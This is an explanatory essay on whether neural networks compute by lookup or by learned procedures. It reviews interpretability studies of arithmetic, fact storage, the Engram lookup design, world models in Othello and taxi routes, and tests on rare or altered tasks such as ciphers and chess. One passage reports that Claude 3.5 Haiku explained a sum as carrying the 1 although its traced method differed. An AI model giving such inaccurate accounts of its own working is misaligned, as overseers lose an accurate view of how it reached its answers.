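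Furman uses "program" to mean a solution made of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. If one piece could use every input, it could be a lookup table. He points out that a network can reproduce any Boolean circuit (a collection of simple logic operations wired together) without becoming enormously larger than the circuit. A network would need exponentially many units to approximate an arbitrary function of many inputs, and the standard proofs that it could do so in effect build a continuous lookup table. Since real networks need far fewer units, Furman infers that real tasks must have a structure that networks can exploit, probably one made of reusable steps.

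The inference is plausible, but he acknowledges that tasks could have other kinds of useful structure. He also says the evidence doesn't show that networks always find programs or consistently prefer simple ones. His definition of a program also requires dividing a network's continuous weights into separate pieces, and it's unclear how to do that.

A large enough decision tree can represent the same functions of yes/no inputs as a network, but some of these functions, such as parity, have a short description as a network and not as a tree. Furman instead contrasts the two by saying that decision trees search a narrow class of functions.

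Wilson had argued a year earlier that a preference for simple solutions isn't special to deep networks. He calls it a soft inductive bias, meaning the model can represent many functions but favours some of them. For example, a curve fitted using powers of x up to x^100, with a heavier penalty on the higher powers, can bend sharply if the data require it but otherwise stays close to a simple curve. Wilson shows that even simple linear models can produce the second fall in test error described earlier.

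So a simplicity bias is weak evidence for Furman's hypothesis. The bias could explain why networks do better than other models only if networks favour functions that are short as programs, rather than functions that are simple in some other way, such as smooth curves or constants with a few exceptions.

### Trees and heuristics also compress

Decision trees can also be built to minimise description length. Suppose adding one test to a tree lengthens its description by 20 bits. If a leaf holds 50 cats and 50 dogs, recording each animal's label takes about 100 bits, so a test that separates them perfectly is worth adding. If the leaf holds 98 cats and two dogs, recording the exceptions takes about 14 bits, so the test would add more bits than it saved. A learner that removes such tests produces a shorter tree that often generalises better, although each answer still comes from the training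 cases in one leaf.

Two heuristics can also compress the table of all sums of two numbers up to 999. The first rounds both numbers to the nearest 5 and looks up the sum of the rounded numbers in a table. For 437 + 285, it gives 435 + 285 = 720. Rounding changes the total by at most 4, so the answer is between 716 and 724. The second heuristic looks up the sum of the last digits, 7 + 5, in a table of single-digit sums. This shows that the answer ends in 2, and the only such number in the range is 722. The first table has 40,401 entries and the second has 100. Together they take about 364,000 bits, a thirtieth of the size of the full table.

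Here is how that method compares with three others that get every sum in the range right. The figures for the trees include their tests.

| Method | Bits for numbers up to 999 | Bits for numbers up to 9,999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full table | 11 million | 1.5 billion |
| Rounded table and last digits | 364,000 | 48 million |
| Two trees, one per number, added together | 40,000 | 560,000 |
| Carrying | 500, plus instructions | 500, plus instructions |

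If researchers measured a network at 40,000 bits, they could rule out the full table but not the pair of trees. They would learn more by training networks on longer and longer numbers and checking whether the networks keep needing more bits.

Even a very short description can be specific to the range of inputs in the task. The five-parameter transformer in *Infinity Machine* carries digits correctly, but its position code repeats every 11 places, presumably to line up the digits of ten-digit numbers. The digits of 20-digit numbers would probably not line up.

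## What is found inside trained networks

The size of a network in bits limits what it can have stored, but doesn't show how it gets its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by tracing the calculations inside trained networks. They have found complete procedures in small networks trained on a single task, and a mixture of approximate calculations, small lookup tables and stored facts in language models.

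Finding a pattern in a network's internal states doesn't show that the network uses it, so researchers change the states and see how the output changes. In an ablation, they switch off part of the network or fix it at its average value. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run into another. For example, they might save a state while the network processes 37 + 85 and insert it when the network processes 20 + 85. If the answer moves from 105 towards 122, that state carries information about the first number that the network uses to produce its answer.

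### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations.

The method is easier to follow with numbers modulo 5. Picture a clock face with five hours, 0 to 4, spaced 72 degrees apart. To add 3 and 4:

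1. Look up the position of each number. The 3 is at 216 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The 4 is at 288 degrees, with a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95.
2. Combine the two positions. If A and B are the angles, then cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives −0.81. Similarly, sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, which gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the position of 2.
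3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined position. The 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81. The highest score belongs to 2, which is correct because 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

With 113 numbers in order around one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that was wrong by 1 would score 0.998, when the right answer scores 1. Using five circles avoids these near-ties. Consecutive numbers are between 45 and 166 degrees apart, depending on the circle. If the five scores are added with equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and its two neighbours get about −2 each.

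Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network:

- Removing the frequency of any one circle from the outputs made the predictions clearly worse. Removing all the frequencies except those five improved them and cut the loss by 70 per cent.
- Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines left the accuracy unchanged.
- Ten directions in the hidden layer carry the position of the sum, as one sine and one cosine for each circle. Without them, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing.

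The network had memorised its training answers before it learned this procedure, as in the grokking experiments described earlier. The procedure then formed gradually over about 8,000 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy rose only as weight decay removed the memorised answers. For much of its training, the network therefore held both the memorised answers and the procedure.

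The finished network still contains a table, because it has to look up each number's position on each circle. This table holds 1,130 sines and cosines, whereas a table of every answer would hold 12,769 entries. Doubling the range of numbers would roughly double the table of positions but quadruple the table of answers.

Networks can also learn ordinary multi-digit addition. Quirke and Barez (2023) found in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that a one-layer transformer split the task into a separate calculation for each digit position, but had a high loss on one rare type of sum. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that they trained a transformer to add and fully verified its method, including for rare cases.

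### How language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using problems such as 226 − 68. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. The transformer's feed-forward layers, which consist of ordinary units, then produce the answer there.

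About 200 units (1.5 per cent) in each of the later feed-forward layers were enough for this. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Another kind responded when the first number was even. Many such units each slightly raise the scores of several numbers, including 158, which ends up with the highest score.

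The researchers compiled a list of these heuristics by hand, and an automatic test matched 91 per cent of the important units to at least one of them. Disabling all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers disabled units from several of the heuristics that applied to a problem. In the model Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

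When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, more heuristics applied than when it got one right, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models and a newer Llama, and described what they found as a procedure. According to them, the models represent a number by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this code a helix, the shape a point traces when it goes round a circle while also moving steadily forward. For 37 + 85, the parts of the code are:

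| Part of the code | 37 | 85 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle of 2 (odd or even) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle of 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Circle of 10 (last digit) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Circle of 100 (last two digits) | 37 | 85 | 22 |
| Size | 37 | 85 | 122 |

The size alone would be enough if the models represented it precisely, but preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J, one of the models, does not. A rough size is still enough to tell 22 from 122, and the circles provide the remaining information.

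Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the code by patching. Inserting GPT-J's own internal state for the first number raised the score of the correct answer by 8.3 points. Inserting a reconstruction from the helix's nine values raised it by 7.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J's middle layers appear to build a helix for the sum, which the later layers turn into an answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step of the procedure, which combines two helices into one. The helix also described the numbers less completely in some other tasks, such as dividing by 5.

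In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another looks up the last digits in a memorised table, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The nearest such number to 92 is 95. This method is similar to the pair of heuristics described earlier, which combined a rounded sum with a last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the 1.

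The table entry for 6 and 9 also contributes to answers that don't look like sums. In one citation, the year of publication was 1995, which is the journal's volume number (36) added to the year before its first volume (1959). The entry was active when the model predicted this year, and replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. A model that stored each phrase separately wouldn't need to share parts like this.

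### Whether the accounts of arithmetic conflict

The three studies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable:

| Study | Main finding | How much it accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Many heuristics, each for a class of inputs | The located parts of Llama3-8B reproduce 96% of its performance; 91% of the important units match a heuristic |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | A helix for each number, combined into a helix for the sum | Formulas for the important units in GPT-J give about 75% of the performance of the real units |
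| Lindsey and colleagues | A rough-size path beside a last-digit lookup | Individual examples only |

The 96 per cent figure shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the network, but it doesn't measure how much of those parts' behaviour their heuristics explain.

The accounts agree on many of the components. A unit that responds to even results could be using the circle of 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be using the size and the circle of 100. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also found that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues consider such features only part of the mechanism.

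Researchers disagree about how the parts combine. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model builds one representation of the sum, which later units use, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that the answer comes from the combined effects of many unrelated heuristics. The patching results favour a shared representation, at least in GPT-J, but a collection of heuristics could build that representation.

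A network using any of these mechanisms can add 37 and 85 correctly without having stored the answer, so all three studies are evidence against a plain lookup table. None of the studies shows a network using an exact procedure that works for numbers of any length. GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5 per cent of the time, and in the main experiments each number was a single symbol.

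### Facts as keys and values

A network can discover the rules of arithmetic, but it usually has to store a fact such as someone's birthplace. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward layers of a transformer work as a memory for such facts. Each unit compares its input with one pattern of weights, called the key. The better the match, the more of a second pattern, called the value, the unit adds to the network's internal state. The researchers found that keys often match particular phrases or topics, and that the values favour words that could plausibly come next.

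This memory isn't strictly a lookup table, because many keys partially match an input and their values add up. The description also fits any feed-forward layer, including the one that Nanda and colleagues found performing trigonometric calculations. To show that a layer stores facts, researchers therefore have to show what its keys respond to.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to particular feed-forward layers. They could edit a single fact by changing weights there, for example making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But in 2023, Hase and colleagues found that edits can work just as well in layers where the tracing doesn't locate the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model had stored the fact.

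Recalling a fact can also take several steps. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined how a model processes the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model's first three layers represented Wales as a country, the next two represented a royal title, and the sixth represented Diana herself.

### A transformer with its own lookup table

A lookup table could supply a familiar name in one step. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds such a table to a transformer. The design, called Engram, comes from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

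Engram uses the last two or three tokens of the text to find rows in large tables of learned numbers. There are far too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so a fixed formula called a hash function assigns each phrase to a row, and unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Engram reduces the resulting confusion by looking up each phrase in several tables with different hash functions.

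The network then multiplies what it has retrieved by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The gate is close to 0 when the retrieved information doesn't fit the context. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues inspected, the gate was high at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

To find the best balance between lookup and computation, the researchers started from a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and moved some of the parameters that are idle for any given token from the experts to the lookup tables. Predictions were best with about 20 to 25 per cent of the idle parameters in the tables. With about 60 per cent there, the model was no better than one without tables.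 In a model with about 10 billion parameters, the best split reduced the loss only slightly, from 1.725 to 1.711.

They then trained two models with 27 billion parameters on the same text, one of them with Engram. The scores were:

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
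| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The tables helped with reasoning at least as much as with facts. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. The fifth layer of the model with Engram corresponded to about the twelfth layer of the model without it, as measured by the similarity of their internal states.

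With the tables switched off after training, the model kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 per cent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. The model had never trained without its tables, so the sudden change could explain part of the drop. Even so, the contrast suggests that the tables mattered much more for recalling facts than for using information in the text.

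DeepSeek has since used the design in a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model has 196 billion Engram parameters, in tables with about 770 million rows in total. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies a version of Engram in a Qwen model.

Engram is good evidence that lookup is an efficient way to handle part of language but a poor way to handle all of it. It's weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, which may not keep their stored facts separate from their computation.

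### Models of a board and a city

A network that predicts sequences might also represent the situation that produces them. Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. They trained a transformer on lists of moves from randomly generated games, without showing it a board or the rules. Only about 0.01 per cent of its predicted moves were illegal.

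They also ran a version of the deletion test, removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and training the network again. About a quarter of the test games began with the missing move, but the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network can't have been recalling whole games.

Li and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square of the board from the transformer's internal states. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares. They then altered those states until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The transformer's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have led to it. So the transformer uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

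Nikankin and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found many separate heuristics inside the Othello network. As with the sums, a large collection of narrow rules could produce a useful shared representation, such as an accurate picture of the board.

Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that good predictions don't guarantee a coherent internal model. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the networks nearly always proposed legal turns. In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the networks allowed exactly the same continuations after two routes to the same corner, and whether they distinguished routes to different corners. The networks often failed on both counts. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some with physically impossible directions.

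A network can often produce a legal turn without representing its exact location, because many corners allow the same turns. This weakness showed up when the researchers forced one network off its route at 1 per cent of turns. The share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random routes handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games did much better on the stricter test than one trained on championship games. So whether a network forms a coherent model can depend on how much of the domain its training data cover.

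### What the explanations leave out

Researchers choose tasks they have some hope of explaining. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Their method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail, replaces the feed-forward layers with a more readable approximation. It leaves some of the model's activity unexplained and takes the attention patterns as given, so it can miss steps that depend on those patterns.

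The studies of arithmetic have a similar bias. For most of their tests, both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark used problems that the models had answered correctly, which makes the mechanism easier to find but reveals less about failures. The results may also depend on how a model receives numbers. Gemma-2-9B, for example, receives each digit separately and must combine them, while a model that receives 37 as one symbol doesn't need to.

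The language models in these arithmetic studies date from 2021 to 2024, and the largest with a stated size has 70 billion parameters. More recent models often write out their working before answering, so they could spread a carrying procedure over many written steps. An account of how a model produces a sum in one step wouldn't cover that.

Researchers can also miss a procedure by looking for it in the wrong form. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found a jumble of frequencies inside the networks, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found an orderly method in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. The transformer turns multiplication into addition using exponents.

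Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, you can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so the seventh power is the same as the first, which is 3. This matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. If you arrange the numbers around a circle in the order of their exponents, multiplication becomes the same kind of rotation that Nanda and colleagues found for addition. The earlier studies had analysed the numbers in their usual order, which hid the pattern.

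## Language models on rare, altered and new problems

The parts of a language model that handle addition work on sums the model has never seen, but its training text contains many sums. Cunningham's theory, set out in the unfinished April 2026 note *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, is about tasks that are rare in the training text. It starts from the claims that language models have more training data than people and are worse at generalising, which imply that models should be bad at rare tasks.

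A task can be rare without being difficult, and Cunningham expects rarity to predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. His example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but the gap would be much larger for a typical language model, because its skill comes mostly from imitation.

In a passage he has marked for correction, Cunningham also uses the theory to explain why models tend to fail at tasks that take people a long time. Long tasks have more steps, so they are more likely to include a rare one. Suppose each step has a 2 per cent chance of being too rare for the model. A 10-step task then has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such step, and a 50-step task has a 36 per cent chance. But a model that failed at random on 2 per cent of steps, common or rare, would have the same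 success rates. The effect of length is therefore poor evidence for the theory, and a good test has to vary rarity while keeping difficulty the same.

### Rare tasks made of common ones

Cunningham allows that a model can succeed at a rare task if it can split the task into common ones. His example is a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia. Hardly any text contains that request, but a great deal of text covers each half.

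A model that can combine stored tasks can do much more than look up answers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so 132 × 832 may itself be rare. A model can get 109,824 by splitting the problem again into nine single-digit products and some additions. By Levesque's standard, a system that does this is multiplying, as long as its method extends to longer numbers. With 1,000 stored tasks and the ability to chain any three of them, a model could do a billion different tasks, which makes the "table" closer to a computer's instruction set.

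The allowance also makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a model succeeds, someone can find common tasks that combine into the task it solved. Under a stricter version, models would need to have seen the way of splitting a problem as well as the pieces. That version would predict failure when every piece is familiar but the way of combining them isn't, which researchers can test.

### Common and rare numbers

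In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-J's accuracy at arithmetic with how often each number occurs in its training text. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and its training text is public. The researchers asked it to multiply and add, with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 per cent of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. It got 88 per cent of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times. It converted decades to years almost perfectly, with hardly any gap, probably because it only had to add a zero.

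A model that had learned a general method of multiplication shouldn't have a gap of 78 points. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues point out that GPT-J did more than 20 points better with 24 than with 23, though the two numbers are almost the same size. Even so, 24 may be easier to multiply by because it can be split into 4 times 6, while 23 is prime.

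Frequency isn't enough for success either. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the arithmetic tests on models of many sizes. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly even late in training, no matter how often the numbers appeared in their data.

### Ciphers with equal difficulty

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns CAT into PNG, and a shift of 12 turns it into OMF. The method is the same, but a shift of 13 is far more common online because people on forums use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers.

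*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on every shift of a shift cipher. The prompt gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3 per cent for every other shift. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a model that counted letter by letter would need more steps for a shift of 13 than for a shift of 12. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used this difference between how common a shift is and how difficult it is to study models that write out their working, and found signs of both memorisation and reasoning.

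OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of o1 on common and rare versions of five tasks. On the standard tests, most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare versions had disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, although it used far more tokens for the second letters.

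The difference returned on harder tasks. o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when they all began with *i*. It also decoded 47 per cent of the cipher messages with the least probable text, against 92 per cent of those with the most probable. Improbable text is no harder to decode by the method, so o1 must have relied partly on what text usually looks like. McCoy and colleagues' results don't suggest that o1 lacked the method, since it decoded rare shifts well when the message was ordinary.

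### Adding a new task to the training text

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) varied the training text, which the studies above did not do. They trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters on different collections of web text and measured how closely the word frequencies in each collection matched those in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). On all ten benchmarks in this comparison, models trained on the collections with the closer match were more accurate.

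They then selected the documents from one collection that best matched seven benchmarks, and trained on the same number of tokens each time. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit improvement in the match, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. The coverage view predicts this result, but documents that share a test's vocabulary also tend to explain its subject, so the models could have learned the subject instead of matching cases.

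To tell the difference, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, invented two tasks that ordinary text doesn't contain and inserted examples at controlled rates while training models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each task used 100 randomly chosen tokens. In one, the model had to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and in the other, add them in modular arithmetic. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing.

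The rates ranged from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer tasks, and they answered both training and held-out examples correctly. For modular addition, only the larger models that saw the task often enough showed grokking. Inside the successful models, a single direction encoded the hidden order. For addition, the researchers found the same kind of circular code as Nanda and colleagues had.

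So a model's success on a task can depend heavily on how often the task occurs, even when the model learns a rule for it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition during training. In a small model, updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned from the last rare example before the next one arrives. A larger model retains more from each example. When they gave models the same total number of examples in bunches separated by long gaps, the models learned the task less well, which supports this explanation.

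A model that fails at a rare task may never have learned the rule, so the failure is weaker evidence that the model works by lookup. Evidence that it relies on stored cases has to come from uneven performance within a task it otherwise does well, as with GPT-4 on ciphers.

### Changing the rules or the numbers

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with one assumption changed. One task used a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap starting squares. Another was addition in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, so 37 + 85 is 133 rather than 122. GPT-4 did clearly worse on the altered tasks than on the usual ones, which a store of familiar answers would explain. But it still did better than guessing on most of them, which such a store would not explain.

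Changing only the names and numbers in a problem is an easier test, since the method stays the same. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems from a public benchmark. They tested 25 models and found accuracy was generally lower on the variants, which they took as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The disagreement is mostly about how precisely 100 questions can measure a model's ability. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the scores on the 50 sets of variants with the original score as if the original were exact. But a model that can solve 80 per cent of problems like these could score several points above or below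 80 on any particular 100.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and that this explained about half of the significant changes that remained. When they reworded the worked examples in the prompt or asked for a short computer program instead of a written solution, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change in any of the four new formats. The causes differed among the other three models. GSM-Symbolic is therefore much weaker evidence that models had memorised the problems than it first appeared. However, the new analysis covers only older open models and leaves out the variants with added irrelevant sentences, on which the original study reported its largest falls in accuracy.

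Reasoning models from 2025 had trouble with a more demanding kind of change. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and doubles the result. If a model is told that the input is 5 and the hidden number is 4, it only has to run the program to get 18. If it is instead told that an input of 3 produced 14 and asked what an input of 5 would have produced, it must first work out that the hidden number is 4. According to *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), o4-mini and QwQ-32B answered almost all questions of the first kind correctly, but fewer than half of the second kind. The second kind is probably rarer in training text, but it also takes an extra step, so rarity may not be the reason for the lower scores.

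Models sometimes clearly answer an altered problem as if it were the usual one. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained further with rewards for correct answers ignored a changed rule in a problem and applied the usual one. The paper's detailed examples were chosen to illustrate this failure, so they can't show how common it is. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models had to count the pieces in pictures of altered chess starting positions. A model that always gave the usual count, 32, would be wrong whenever a piece was missing. The three models that reasoned before answering each got more than 26 per cent right, and the two that didn't got less than 10 per cent.

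Newer models haven't mastered altered premises either. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tracing the consequences of imagined changes to the world. All six scored well below perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical questions. But the questions are open-ended and involve long chains of consequences, and people would find many of them hard too.

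### The same chess rules in strange positions

Chess allows a cleaner test because researchers can make a position unfamiliar without changing the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- **Familiar:** positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
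- **Random moves:** positions reached by ten random legal moves on each side, and absent from the database.
- **Random placement:** the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, placed on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and counted how often it proposed an illegal one. With the lowest reasoning settings, the results for the two newest models were:

| Model | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement |
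| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also proposed illegal moves in at least 70 per cent of the positions with randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a player who has learned them should still follow them in an unfamiliar one.

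The rules are the same in the randomly placed positions, but they may be harder to follow. The kings often have no pawns in front of them, and the player to move may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal. A player who knew how every piece moves but sometimes overlooked a check would make more mistakes here, even if the positions were familiar. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the three kinds of position differ in more than familiarity.

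The researchers counted any answer that didn't follow chess notation as an illegal move. Such answers made up 14.4 per cent of all Claude's answers and nearly half of its illegal moves. The overall pattern held when the researchers used a second notation that the models had also supplied, so errors in notation alone don't explain it.

GPT-5 played much better with more reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Going from minimal to moderate reasoning reduced the average loss from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions, and from about 846 to 299 (roughly the value of a bishop) in positions with randomly placed pieces. Because the percentage fall was larger in familiar positions, they suggest that reasoning mainly improves the use of stored patterns. However, the absolute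 fall was larger in the random positions, at about 547 points per move compared with 40. The familiar positions had little room for improvement in absolute terms, so neither comparison settles what the reasoning does.

None of this tests Cunningham's comparison with people, because Pleiss and colleagues included no human players. People depend on familiar patterns too. In 1973, Chase and Simon found that a chess master could reconstruct a position from a real game much better than a beginner could, but lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. A master would probably still make legal moves on a random board, but researchers would have to measure how often masters make illegal ones.

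### Familiar steps in long or unusual combinations

Problems with many steps test whether a model can combine steps that it does well separately. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell close to zero for longer numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplications, and it did very well on new problems of the same lengths but failed on longer ones. When models got an answer right, the training data were more likely to contain the same partial calculations. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations instead of learning the procedure.

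These models had to produce many steps with little room to check them, but later models can write far more. Shojaee and colleagues tested several of these later models in 2025 on puzzles of adjustable length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11. The researchers suggested that river-crossing examples of this size are scarce online. However, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a simple recipe gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while the river crossing requires a search with some moves that seem to go backwards.

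The most recent test of this kind uses chess puzzles in which the solver sees a position and has to work out the moves that led to it, or prove which moves must have come last. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave 12 such puzzles to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and tested it on each puzzle twice with the ability to run code and twice without. The final answer was correct in 2 of 24 attempts without code and in 6 of 24 with it.

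One puzzle asked for a legal game of exactly 45 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Astra found a game of 47 and claimed that 45 was impossible because a pawn blocked the bishop. It assumed that the pawn had to reach the blocking square before the bishop passed through, but in the 45-move solution the bishop goes first.

These puzzles come close to the stricter version of Cunningham's theory. Astra presumably knows the rules of chess, but the puzzles require using them in an unusual way. Pricope suggests that the failures arise because puzzle archives usually print the solution without explaining how to find it, so the training text contains few worked examples. He didn't measure how many it contains.

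The scores also exaggerate how badly Astra does, since Pricope chose most of the puzzles partly because Astra had failed them. His earlier screening, in which Astra tried 58 puzzles twice each without code and solved 11 both times, gives a fairer picture. The way he chose the puzzles also makes the apparent benefit of code unreliable. Some of the earlier failures will have been bad luck, so a second round of attempts would look better even without code.

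The puzzles are also hard by design, and finding a legal game of 45 moves takes a long search even for someone who knows the technique. One could test his explanation by giving the model a few dozen fully explained puzzles and then new ones of the same difficulty. The model should improve a great deal if the problem is a lack of worked examples, but not if the difficulty lies in the search.

### The documents that an answer depends on

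Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which training documents language models rely on when they answer questions. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Half of the questions asked for facts, and the other half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents affected the probability of a given answer, using influence functions, which approximate the effect of training the model without a document.

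The most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were about 7 per cent and zero, although some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The documents that most influenced the mathematical questions often explained the method or contained code for it. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers.

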